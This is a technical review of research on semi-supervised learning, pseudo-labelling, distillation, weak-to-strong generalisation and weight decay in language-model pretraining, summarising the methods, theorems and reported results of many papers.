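A poorly regularised baseline can make unlabelled images look more useful than they are. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) gave several semi-supervised methods and a labelled-only baseline the same network and 1,000 tuning trials each. One of the methods, the Π-model, is a simple form of consistency regularisation. An earlier study had reported that it cut the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new comparison it cut the error from 20.26% to 16.37%, so the gain shrank from over 22 percentage points to about 4.

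The best semi-supervised method in the comparison had an error of 13.13%. Oliver and colleagues reached 13.4% without unlabelled images by using a larger network, heavier weight decay and stronger augmentation. They acknowledge that comparing different networks is unfair, but the result shows that regularisation alone can achieve a great deal with few labels. Pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs gave an even lower error of 12.09%, or 12.91% after they removed the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10.

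FixMatch later reached an error of 4.3% with the same number of labels, far below all these figures. So its advantage over labelled-only training is too large for a weak baseline to explain, at least on this dataset. Results may be worse when the unlabelled images come from other sources. Oliver and colleagues found that unlabelled images of the wrong classes could raise the error above that of labelled-only training.

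They also object that researchers often tune these methods on thousands of labelled validation images, which a real project with few labels would not have. Without them, weight decay is hard to tune. If someone with 250 labels sets aside 50 for validation and the true error is 5%, the measured error has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Fifty images are probably enough to notice a tenfold mistake in weight decay but not to choose between nearby values. This makes a default that works on several datasets, as 0.0005 did for FixMatch, valuable.

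### A noisy student with a fixed teacher

FixMatch's pseudo-labels change as the network trains. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used a separate teacher instead. They trained the teacher on ImageNet and had it label about 300 million other photographs. After filtering these and balancing the classes, they had 81 million distinct unlabelled images. They trained a new student on both these images and ImageNet, then used the student as the teacher for the next round.

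The teacher labels clean images with its dropout switched off, whereas the student learns under three kinds of noise:

- strong image alterations
- dropout, at a rate of 0.5 in the final layer
- stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training, with the last layer skipped 20% of the time

The student must therefore match the teacher under harder conditions. Soft pseudo-labels worked about as well as hard ones. This result is consistent with the standstill argument, which applies to a model that starts from its current weights and sees the same inputs.

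After three rounds the student reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier network of the same family. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 points of the gain to a larger network and 2.9 to their training method. Those 2.9 points combine the effects of extra images, noise and repeated rounds, so they do not measure the effect of noise alone. A more controlled comparison used a teacher and student of the same size, only one round, and supervised baselines that also had strong augmentation. The gain was about 0.8 points at every size. Unlabelled images evidently helped beyond augmentation, even with over a million labelled examples, but much less than they helped FixMatch with 250.

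### How consistency corrects wrong pseudo-labels

A student model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from if most wrongly labelled images resemble correctly labelled ones. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this that covers deep networks in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*.

Two images are neighbours if permitted alterations, plus a small extra change, can turn both into the same image. A class has expansion factor c if every sufficiently small set of its images has a neighbourhood at least c times as probable as the set, capped at the probability of the whole class. This means no small group of cat pictures is cut off from the rest. The theorem also assumes that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. Let μ be the probability that a permitted alteration of an image can change its true class.

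If the pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of each class and c exceeds 3, the classifier that best balances fitting the pseudo-labels against being consistent satisfies

error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

With c = 6, μ near zero and 10% of pseudo-labels wrong, the new classifier's error is at most 4%.

The proof uses consistency to show that a classifier that gets one image wrong also gets neighbouring images wrong. For example, a class might have 1,000 images, 100 of them with wrong pseudo-labels, and the new classifier might be perfectly consistent but still get 50 of those 100 wrong.

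1. By expansion, the 50 images have at least 300 neighbours in the class, counting themselves. At most 100 of these have wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 200 have correct ones.
2. By consistency, the classifier gives each neighbour the same answer as the misclassified image next to it. It is therefore wrong on those 200 images too, and disagrees with their correct pseudo-labels.
3. Correcting the 50 mistakes would create only 50 disagreements with wrong pseudo-labels and would remove at least 200 others. The classifier therefore cannot be the best one.

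The two sides are equal at 20 images, since 6 × 20 − 100 = 20. At most 20 of the wrongly labelled images can therefore stay wrong, and by a similar argument there are at most 20 mistakes among the rest, which gives the 4%. Without the consistency requirement, step 2 fails, and a classifier that copies every pseudo-label fits perfectly.

Wei and colleagues tested the expansion assumption on photographs made by an image generator. A classifier got about 6.3% of them wrong, and about 20% of the images had a misclassified neighbour that looked very similar. The expansion factor for that set of mistakes is therefore about 3.2, just above the required 3. This is encouraging, but the theorem needs expansion for every small set, which is much harder to check.

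They also tested consistency on networks that had to adapt to a new kind of image. For a network trained on plain MNIST digits and tested on digits with altered backgrounds, pseudo-labels alone raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.7%, and adding consistency raised it to 79.8%. For a pair of photograph datasets, consistency added only 0.3 points. The consistency term used tiny disruptive changes to the inputs, which also worked poorly in FixMatch.

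The guarantee applies to the best solution with unlimited unlabelled data, and weight decay plays no part in it. Weights matter only in a further bound for finite data, which contains a term proportional to

(sum of the layers' weight norms) / (margin × √n)

where n is the number of unlabelled examples and the margin measures how far one can disturb the network's layers before its prediction changes. Smaller weights tighten this bound if the margin does not shrink with them. The theorem does not specify how strong a penalty to use, or whether training needs one to reach a good solution. It is also a uniform convergence bound, the type that Nagarajan and Kolter found could grow with the training set. In the experiments, Wei and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.0005 throughout, so they provide no evidence on its strength either.

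### Confidence thresholds and confirmation bias

Consistency training can also spread errors. If a network confidently labels ginger cats as foxes, FixMatch trains it to label distorted images of those cats as foxes too. Researchers call this confirmation bias. *DualFete* (2025) describes it as a cycle in which the model becomes more confident in its errors and harder to correct. The earlier remedies it cites include softer labels from blended images and a minimum share of labelled examples in each batch.

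FixMatch's threshold removes uncertain pseudo-labels but not confident mistakes. Sohn and colleagues measured its effect at the end of training with 250 labels:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images used (%) | Wrong pseudo-labels among them (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 6.40 |
| 0.75 | 99.8 | 5.4 | 5.09 |
| 0.95 | 98.1 | 3.5 | 4.84 |
| 0.99 | 92.1 | 2.1 | 5.05 |

The threshold made a difference of about 1.6 points, far less than the strong alterations did. It may matter more on harder datasets, where a high threshold would exclude many more images. *MTSSL* (2026) describes this loss of pseudo-labels as the main drawback of a fixed high threshold. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) calls the theoretical justification for thresholds heuristic.

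A threshold on the top probability also ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, as *CoVar* (2026) points out. An image with one strong rival class may need different treatment from one whose remaining probability is spread over many classes.

Newer methods adapt the threshold. FlexMatch sets one for each class, and FreeMatch adjusts its thresholds during training. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared both with FixMatch, using pretrained networks. With one label per class on CIFAR-100, the error was 53.2% for FixMatch, 42.7% for FlexMatch and 38.1% for FreeMatch. On TissueMNIST, a medical image dataset, FixMatch did slightly better than the other two with 100 labels, but the differences were similar in size to the variation between runs.

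Images below the threshold often lie near the boundary between classes, where labels would be most informative, so Jiang and colleagues trained a second network to correct some of the discarded pseudo-labels. Returning the corrected examples to training lowered the error by 1.5 points on average across five methods and six settings. Returning the same examples with their original pseudo-labels gave a higher error than discarding them.

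Labelled examples can also correct the bias directly. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, used a fixed teacher and updates based on the loss

labelled loss + λ × (pseudo-label loss on unlabelled examples − pseudo-label loss on labelled examples)

The teacher makes the same kinds of error on labelled and unlabelled data, so on average the two pseudo-label terms cancel and the labelled loss alone determines the target. If the teacher is accurate, these terms reduce random variation in the updates. The best λ falls as the teacher gets worse, and Shoham and colleagues adjust it during training. The correction needs labelled examples that the teacher has not memorised. If the teacher has fitted them exactly, its pseudo-labels there contain no errors to subtract, and the two terms no longer cancel.

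### Starting from pretrained networks

FixMatch left little room for improvement on CIFAR-10. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) lists an accuracy of 95.7% for FixMatch with 4,000 labels and 96.9% for the best later method. By 2024, many projects started from networks that had learned general visual features from very large collections of images. Common examples are CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

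Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested whether unlabelled images still help such networks. They used six datasets, including satellite images, retinal scans and road scenes, on which the pretrained features alone were not sufficient, with two amounts of labelled data for each. To compare training methods, they either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. SoftMatch, one of the methods in the table, gives uncertain pseudo-labels less weight instead of discarding them. The figures are average accuracies over the 12 settings, in per cent.

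| Network and update | Labelled only | FixMatch | SoftMatch | Self-training on one model's labels | Self-training on four models' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all weights | 47.4 | 43.7 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 60.8 |
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 60.5 |
| DINOv2, all weights | 43.5 | 38.3 | 40.1 | 44.6 | 60.6 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 61.2 |

FixMatch did worse on average than labelled-only training in every row. Limiting the update to a small addition, which is a form of explicit regularisation, raised accuracy by about 8 to 13 points for labelled-only training and by 9 to 10 for FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy pseudo-labels can damage a pretrained network's general features when training can change all its weights.

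The comparison somewhat favours labelled-only training. Its augmentation strength (weak or strong), use of stochastic depth and size of the LoRA addition could be tuned, while the semi-supervised runs used fixed values. The labelled-only runs also trained for more passes. Weight decay was 0.0005 in every run, so the study does not test whether pretrained networks need more or less of it.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With DINOv2 and LoRA, SoftMatch raised accuracy on satellite images with two labels per class from 63.1% to 79.5%. On a task of judging distances in road scenes, it lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 27.9%. *Erasing the Bias* (2024) reports that pretrained networks can favour some groups of classes because their pretraining data were unbalanced, and a network that labels its own data may reinforce this preference.

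Self-training on one model's labels changed the average by between −3.1 and +1.1 points. Training on labels averaged over four models (CLIP and DINOv2, each adapted in two ways) raised it by about 5 to 17 points over labelled-only training, without a confidence threshold. The four models had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes, so averaging removed some errors that a single model would have passed on to its student.

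## From 2021: Students that fit another model's labels exactly

Ordinary self-training can stall because a model's predictions already match its own pseudo-labels. A new student's predictions initially differ from those of a separate teacher, so the student has to change to fit the teacher's labels. The result depends partly on the number of labels. If they cover practically every possible input, a student that fits them exactly copies the teacher, including its mistakes. If the student has more weights than labels, many different solutions fit the labels exactly, and the one that training finds may predict better than the teacher.

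### A large teacher for a small student

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Double Descent*, used it to give smaller models, which take less compute to run, some of the benefit of overparameterisation. They trained a very large teacher until it had memorised its labelled examples, used it to label a larger set of new inputs, and trained students of various sizes on those labels.

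In a small test, models learned to tell handwritten 4s from 9s using random ReLU features and a tiny ridge penalty. The teacher had 10,000 features and learned from 1,991 labelled images, then labelled 5,895 others for the students. Students with up to about 4,000 features had a lower test error than models of the same size trained on the 1,991 true labels. The larger training set moved the double descent peak towards larger models, so the small ones were no longer close to it.

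The main experiments used convolutional networks and no early stopping:

| Dataset | Images with true labels, for the teacher | Images labelled by the teacher, for the students |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16,500 | 33,500 |
| House-number digits | 72,526 | 531,862 |
| ImageNet, at reduced resolution | 256,233 | 1,024,934 |

On the house numbers and ImageNet, small students outperformed networks of the same size trained on the teacher's original data, even with hard labels. On CIFAR-10, hard labels gave no clear improvement, and soft labels helped only the smallest students. Soft labels did better than hard ones in every experiment.

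In another ImageNet comparison, the teacher's accuracy seemed to matter more than the quality of its probabilities. Smaller teachers gave better probability estimates, as measured by log loss, but students trained on the largest teacher's hard labels did better than students trained on the smaller teachers' soft labels. Most of these results come from single runs, although five repetitions on CIFAR-10 gave similar curves.

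Cotter and colleagues also proved a bound on the student's excess error, with three parts:

- a sampling error of order √(log(number of possible students)/number of pseudo-labelled inputs)
- the error that remains because the student is too simple to match the teacher
- the average distance between the teacher's labels and an ideal set of labels

The ideal labels can be hard, with all the probability on one class, so a teacher that is far too confident can still be good if it usually picks the most likely class. The first part is a uniform convergence bound, which is useful for a small student with many pseudo-labels but not for one large enough to memorise them. Cotter and colleagues did not expect any student to outperform the large teacher, so their work does not address whether a student can correct its teacher's mistakes.

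### Interpolating poor labels and beating the teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a more capable student learns from a less capable teacher and outperforms it. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied the effect in language models. Wu and Sahai (2025) proved in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that it can happen even when the student fits every wrong pseudo-label and the teacher is barely better than chance.

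Both of their models are minimum-norm interpolators, and the true label is the sign of a single coordinate. Each model has a few strong directions, which include the true one, and a great many weak directions. The models differ in how much the strong directions stand out. This example fits their set-up:

- The teacher learns from 1,000 correctly labelled examples. It has ten directions with variance 10 and ten million with variance 1.
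- The student learns only from the teacher's hard labels on new inputs. It has ten directions with variance 10,000 and a billion with variance 1.

The teacher's features are rescaled versions of some of the student's, so the student could copy the teacher perfectly. Direct calculation, using the survival and contamination formulas for classification, gives the teacher an error of about 47%. The student does much better:

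| Pseudo-labels | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 25% |
| 50,000 | 12% |

The teacher's score is mostly noise from its ten million weak directions, with a small contribution from the true direction. In the student's strong directions, the pseudo-labels look like a faint signal plus random noise, and averaging over 50,000 of them brings out the signal. As in benign interpolation, the student's weak directions absorb the rest of each pseudo-label with little effect on new predictions. The teacher's errors follow a pattern, but it lies in directions that carry little weight in the student's fit.

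For the general theorem, suppose the student has n^p features, of which n^r are strong and together hold a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance. The teacher has its own values p′, q′ and r′. There are n true labels and n^u pseudo-labels, with u above 1. As n grows, the theorem gives two phases:

- The student's error goes to zero if u > q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)).
- The student's error goes to one half if u is below that value.

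The teacher's own error approaches one half if p′ + 1 < 2(q′ + r′). The teacher in the example meets this condition, and the boundary is at 10,000 pseudo-labels. The theorem also requires u to be below an upper limit, here 100,000 pseudo-labels. At realistic sizes the change is gradual, as it was in Wu and Sahai's simulations with n = 50.

The stated result for the second phase seems too pessimistic. Suppose the teacher and student have the same features, with p = 3, q = 1.7, r = 0.1 and u = 1.2. Wu and Sahai's results for true labels then imply that the teacher's error goes to zero, and that the student would succeed with this many true labels. Nearly all the student's pseudo-labels are therefore correct, yet according to the formula it does no better than chance. This objection doesn't affect the first phase, which contains the surprising result.

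The result depends heavily on the student's features, which must already single out a few directions that include the true one. In Wu and Sahai's account, pretraining does this. In the example, the student would have an error of only 5 to 6% if it learned from the teacher's 1,000 true labels, so the pseudo-labels are useful only when those labels are unavailable. Wu and Sahai also identify cases where n true labels are too few for the student but many pseudo-labels are enough.

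If the true direction does not line up with one of the strong ones, they expect the error to move between intermediate levels rather than from one half to zero. They also expect the student to copy the teacher if the teacher's mistakes lie in a direction of intermediate variance and there are enough pseudo-labels, or if pseudo-labels far outnumber the student's features. The billion weak directions act as a very large implicit penalty, even though training has no explicit one.

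### Language models that learn their supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues trained small pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on true labels, then fine-tuned larger ones on the small models' predictions. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of the same student trained on true labels − teacher's accuracy)

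If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the student trained on true labels 80%, the share is one half.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the size of the improvement varied widely between tasks. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of it with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

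The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. It was learning kinds of mistake that recurred in new examples, rather than memorising particular examples. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires true labels. Early stopping based on the teacher's labels recovered about 10 points less, so it gave only about a third of the benefit.

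Burns and colleagues then added a confidence loss, which rewards confident predictions by the student even when they differ from the teacher's labels. It resembles a method from semi-supervised learning that favours confident predictions on unlabelled inputs. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the advantage of using true labels rather than the teacher's labels to decide when to stop training, to about 5 points. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

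These results are good evidence that restraining the fit to a weak teacher's labels can help a lot. They do not test what happens when students fit the labels exactly, because the students trained only briefly and disagreed with some of the labels. When Burns and colleagues compared students trained without early stopping, the larger ones copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than the smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Capacity alone therefore does not determine how much a student copies.

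### Stopping before the student becomes a copy

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that weak-to-strong generalisation does not require a model as capable as GPT-4. They used networks with one hidden layer of random, fixed units, and trained only the output weights. The teacher has few units and the student has very many. The student is trained on the teacher's predictions for unlimited inputs, so it reproduces the teacher exactly if training continues to the end.

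Early stopping helps because gradient descent learns some patterns sooner than others. By time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in the teacher's output, where ψ is larger for patterns that the student's features express strongly. If the true signal has ψ = 1 and the teacher's mistakes have ψ = 0.01, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the signal and 5% of the mistakes. By t = 1,000 it has learned nearly all of both.

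In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculated how much stopping training at the right time can reduce the student's error. Let E be the teacher's squared error as a share of the target's variance. For a target made of patterns that all have the same ψ, their formulas split E into two parts. One part, E², arises because the teacher systematically understates the target. The other, E(1 − E), comes from the teacher's particular random units. Stopping at the right time removes most of the second part but none of the first. If the teacher's error is 10%, the student's error can therefore fall to the order of 1%, but no lower than 1%. Medvedev and colleagues had proved a similar lower limit. Oliveira and Paquette derived their formulas by assuming that the features behave like Gaussian ones, and their simulations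 support this assumption.

The right time to stop training depends on the target. If one part of the target takes much longer to learn than another, the student may copy the teacher's mistakes about one while it is still learning the other. In one such case, with inputs in d dimensions, the teacher's error is of order d^(−3) and the best student's is of order d^(−5), which is larger than the square of the teacher's error, d^(−6). Whenever training stops, the student cannot recover a part of the target that the teacher could not represent at all.

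In this theory, a student's error cannot be below 81% if its teacher's error is 90%. This seems to conflict with Wu and Sahai's result, mainly because the theory uses squared error and their result is about classification accuracy. In the example with 50,000 pseudo-labels, the student's predictions are in the right direction but only about 2% of the right size. Its squared error is therefore about 96% of the error from always predicting zero, although it classifies 88% of inputs correctly.

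Wu and Sahai's student has far more weights than pseudo-labels, so it can fit them all and still differ from the teacher on other inputs. With unlimited pseudo-labels, a student that fit them all would be a copy of the teacher, so something has to prevent an exact fit if the two are to differ.

A ridge penalty can do the same job as early stopping. Oliveira and Paquette cite work by Moniri and Hassani in which a student trained by ridge regression outperforms its teacher because its penalty is better chosen. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* reports that such a student's test error can also fall at a faster rate than the teacher's. In an older experiment with finite data, from *Student-Teacher Learning from Clean Inputs to Noisy Inputs* (2021), students with 20,000 hidden units also had a lower test error when stopped early than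 when trained to zero loss.

### When similar inputs correct the labels

Another theory is based on which inputs resemble each other. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built on the expansion argument of Wei and colleagues, in which wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours. They relaxed the requirement that a student be consistent on all of an input's neighbours, so that it only needs to give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. They also allowed the teacher to leave many inputs unlabelled.

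Lang and colleagues give the example of a crude rule for labelling film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and leaves it unlabelled otherwise. A student that only counts words can fit this rule perfectly by giving weight to those two words and ignoring the rest. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and has no basis for classifying the unlabelled reviews. Lang and colleagues note that a ridge penalty could prevent this solution.

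They instead trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. These are the error rates in per cent, with the worst of five runs for the student:

| True class | Rule, on reviews it labels | Student, on the same reviews | Student, on reviews the rule leaves unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| Positive | 33 | 35 | 29 |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference. Lang and colleagues estimated expansion by generating paraphrases of the reviews, and found it much weaker for positive reviews. Their bounds on the student's error were 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. The estimates rely on a heuristic search for the worst case, and the experiment covers only one task, but few studies of expansion test the assumption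 at all.

If a student agreed with the rule on every review the rule labels, including new ones, it would have the same error as the rule on those reviews. To correct the rule's mistakes, the student must therefore disagree with it on some of them. This is compatible with Wu and Sahai's theorem, in which the student agrees with the teacher on every training input but often disagrees on new ones.

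### Retraining on the same examples

Self-distillation trains a new model on an earlier model's outputs for the same training inputs. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett studied it for kernel regression in 2020 and, according to Wu and Sahai, found that it regularises the model by making the patterns with the largest eigenvalues more prominent. With a ridge penalty λ, one fit multiplies each pattern in the labels by k/(k + λ), where k is the pattern's eigenvalue in the matrix of similarities between training inputs. If λ stays the same, T successive fits multiply it by (k/(k + λ))^T.

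| Procedure | Share kept of a pattern with k = 100 | Share kept of a pattern with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One fit with λ = 1 | 99% | 50% |
| Five successive fits with λ = 1 | 95% | 3% |
| One fit with λ = 31 | 76% | 3% |

Repetition therefore acts like a growing penalty, but it separates strong patterns from weak ones more sharply than a single large penalty does. If λ is zero, the first model fits every label exactly and each later model reproduces the first, so repetition can only amplify existing regularisation.

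Javanmard and colleagues used approximate message passing to work out how their combination of predictions and noisy labels performs over many rounds. For large datasets, accuracy follows a simple recursion in η, the ratio of signal to noise in the model's weights. Each round replaces η² with F(η²), where the function F never decreases. A poor model improves until it reaches a value that F leaves unchanged, while a model that starts above that value can get worse.

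Even the best choice of targets can harm a good model, because each round computes new weights from the noisy labels and the current predictions. The exception, in this theory, is a model that was itself first trained on those labels. Using the original labels unchanged is a permitted choice and would give that model again, so the best choice does at least as well.

Javanmard and colleagues tested a practical version on features from a pretrained ResNet-50, after flipping 45% of the training labels. They compared it with retraining on the model's hard predictions and with retraining only on examples where the prediction and the given label agree. These are average test accuracies (%) over three runs, with ten rounds of retraining.

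| Task | First model | Hard predictions | Agreeing examples only | Combined targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 64.6 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| Pho or ramen in food photographs | 58.1 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 76.6 |

The difference between the last two methods is within the variation between runs on the X-rays but much larger on the food photographs, although accuracy with the combined targets had a standard deviation of 6 points on the photographs. The advantage took several rounds to appear. After one round, training only on agreeing examples was the most accurate method on both tasks.

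## From 2023: Weight decay in language models trained on unlabelled text

Pretraining language models is now the main use of unlabelled data. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next token, so the text supplies every target. Labels, such as people's ratings of answers, come later and in much smaller numbers.

How much such a model can overfit depends mainly on how many times it trains on the same text. In a single pass over vast text, the model predicts each passage before training on it, so the training loss is close to the loss on new text and the model cannot interpolate. If developers repeat a limited text many times, a large enough model can memorise it. Repetition is likely to become more common, because the computing power used for pretraining has grown about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text has grown only about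 3% a year.

### A single pass over plentiful text

Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, which GPT-3's developers described as a small amount of regularisation. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested its effect in a single pass over the training data. They trained GPT-2 networks with 124 million parameters on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text, with weight decay of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Even without weight decay, the gap between training and test loss was close to zero, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Yet the final training loss was lower with weight decay, whereas a penalty that restrained the fit would have raised it.

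The explanation lies in the size of the training steps. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, updates the weights by

new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × (rescaled gradient)

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The rescaling makes the update's size nearly independent of the gradient's size, so the change in the weights' direction depends on η divided by the length of the weight vector. Weight decay keeps the weights shorter and so makes each step larger in relative terms. Larger steps move the model away from its random starting point faster but add more noise. The noise fades as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, which is when the runs with weight decay overtook the others.

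To check this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a network without weight decay but adjusted its learning rate to give the same relative step sizes. Its loss curve matched the original's throughout training. This is strong evidence for networks of that size, but they did no large-scale runs.

Weight decay also prevented training failures that a learning-rate schedule did not prevent. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format that speeds up training, all three runs without weight decay failed late in training at a learning rate of 0.001. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the failures, but slowed training.

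D'Angelo and colleagues go further, saying that weight decay "is never useful as an explicit regularizer", even over many passes through the data. Their image networks reached zero training error with or without weight decay, but had lower test error with it. Networks with the same final training loss and weight length could still have different test errors, depending on the learning rate used earlier in training. They conclude that weight decay helps by keeping the training loss from vanishing, which also keeps the noise in the gradient steps from vanishing. In their concluding section they write "seldom" instead of "never", which fits the evidence better.

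### Many passes over limited text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the training text at 200 million tokens, allowed any number of passes, and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With weight decay at 0.1, too many passes made the loss on new text rise while the training loss kept falling, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one even when the learning rate and number of passes were tuned for each size.

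They then tuned weight decay as well:

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay values are 8 to 32 times the usual 0.1. The 1.4-billion-parameter model trains for about 6,100 steps over eight passes through the data. By calculation from its learning rate, weight decay of 0.1 alone would shrink a starting weight to about 74% of its size over that run, and 3.2 would shrink it to less than 0.01%. The usual setting therefore has little time to take effect in such a short run.

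With this tuning done separately for each model size, loss fell steadily as models grew, as ridge theory predicts for linear models. Loss did not fall steadily when Kim and colleagues used the 150-million-parameter model's best weight decay for all sizes. Heavy weight decay also slowed progress early in training and gave a lower loss only near the end, so comparing settings halfway through would have meant choosing the wrong one.

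Averaging the outputs of several independently trained models helped more than making one model larger. The table gives the loss on new text, where a loss of 3.75 corresponds to choosing among about 43 equally likely tokens and 3.17 to about 24. The limits were extrapolated from fitted curves.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Single models, weight decay 0.1 | 3.75 |
| One 300-million model, tuned weight decay | 3.57 |
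| Single models, tuned weight decay, limit of size | 3.43 |
| Eight 300-million models, averaged | 3.32 |
| One 300-million student of those eight | 3.36 |
| 300-million models, limit of number | 3.27 |
| Limit of both size and number | 3.17 |

Members of a large ensemble usually did best with twice as many passes over the data and half as much weight decay as was best for a single model. Each member then overfits more, but averaging removes much of the resulting error. The best amount of regularisation therefore depends on whether a model will be used alone or in an ensemble.

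The student in the table learned from real text mixed with text generated by the ensemble, and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A new 300-million model trained on real text and the output of a single model of the same size reached about 3.43, well below the 3.57 from ordinary training. The standstill argument does not apply here because the new model started from random weights and also learned from real text.

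Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the lowest limit. Without extrapolation, the figures are 2.09 times for the best single model and 3.75 times for five 1.4-billion-parameter models. The best weight decay fell as the amount of text grew, and weight decay did not help when they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on four billion tokens of mathematics. A weakness of the study is that the 1.4-billion-parameter model had fewer layers than the 600-million one, which may have contributed to its poor result at the standard setting. All these runs were tuned for the lowest loss on new text, not an exact fit, so they measure the harm from fitting repeated text too closely rather than the effect of interpolation itself.

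### Replications and a dispute over batch size

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main result with 100 million tokens. A 257-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.88 with weight decay at the standard 0.1, and 3.42 with strong weight decay and joint tuning. Most of a reported advantage of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, also came from comparing them with a poorly regularised baseline, as with the semi-supervised image classifiers of 2018. At the standard setting, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60, well below the ordinary model's 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered it to 3.48, about level with the ordinary model's 3.42.

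Masking still helped a little. Xu and colleagues added a second loss, for which an ordinary model predicts the next token with some earlier tokens masked. This lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that the method helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies which alterations of this kind reduce overfitting.

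Strong weight decay has a cost when text is plentiful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and fitted their losses with a formula, which in its simplest form is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens, and R the number of passes after the first. The first three terms are a standard formula that treats repeated text as new. The last term accounts for overfitting. It is zero in a single pass and grows with repetition and with the number of parameters per token. For a 250-million-parameter model and 16 passes, it is 37.5P with 100 million tokens but only 3.75P with a billion.

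Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but it increased the single-pass loss at every compute budget. Strong weight decay therefore helps only when the data is repeated enough times. With 250 million tokens, the researchers used the fitted law to choose the model size and number of passes for each setting, then trained those models. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

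| Computing operations | Perplexity, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 10 × 10¹⁸ | 23.13 | 20.34 |

At the standard weight decay setting, extra computing soon stopped helping. These results are compatible with those of D'Angelo and colleagues, who found that weight decay of 0.1 and 0.3 worked better than none in a single pass over the data, but did not report results for values as high as 1.0.

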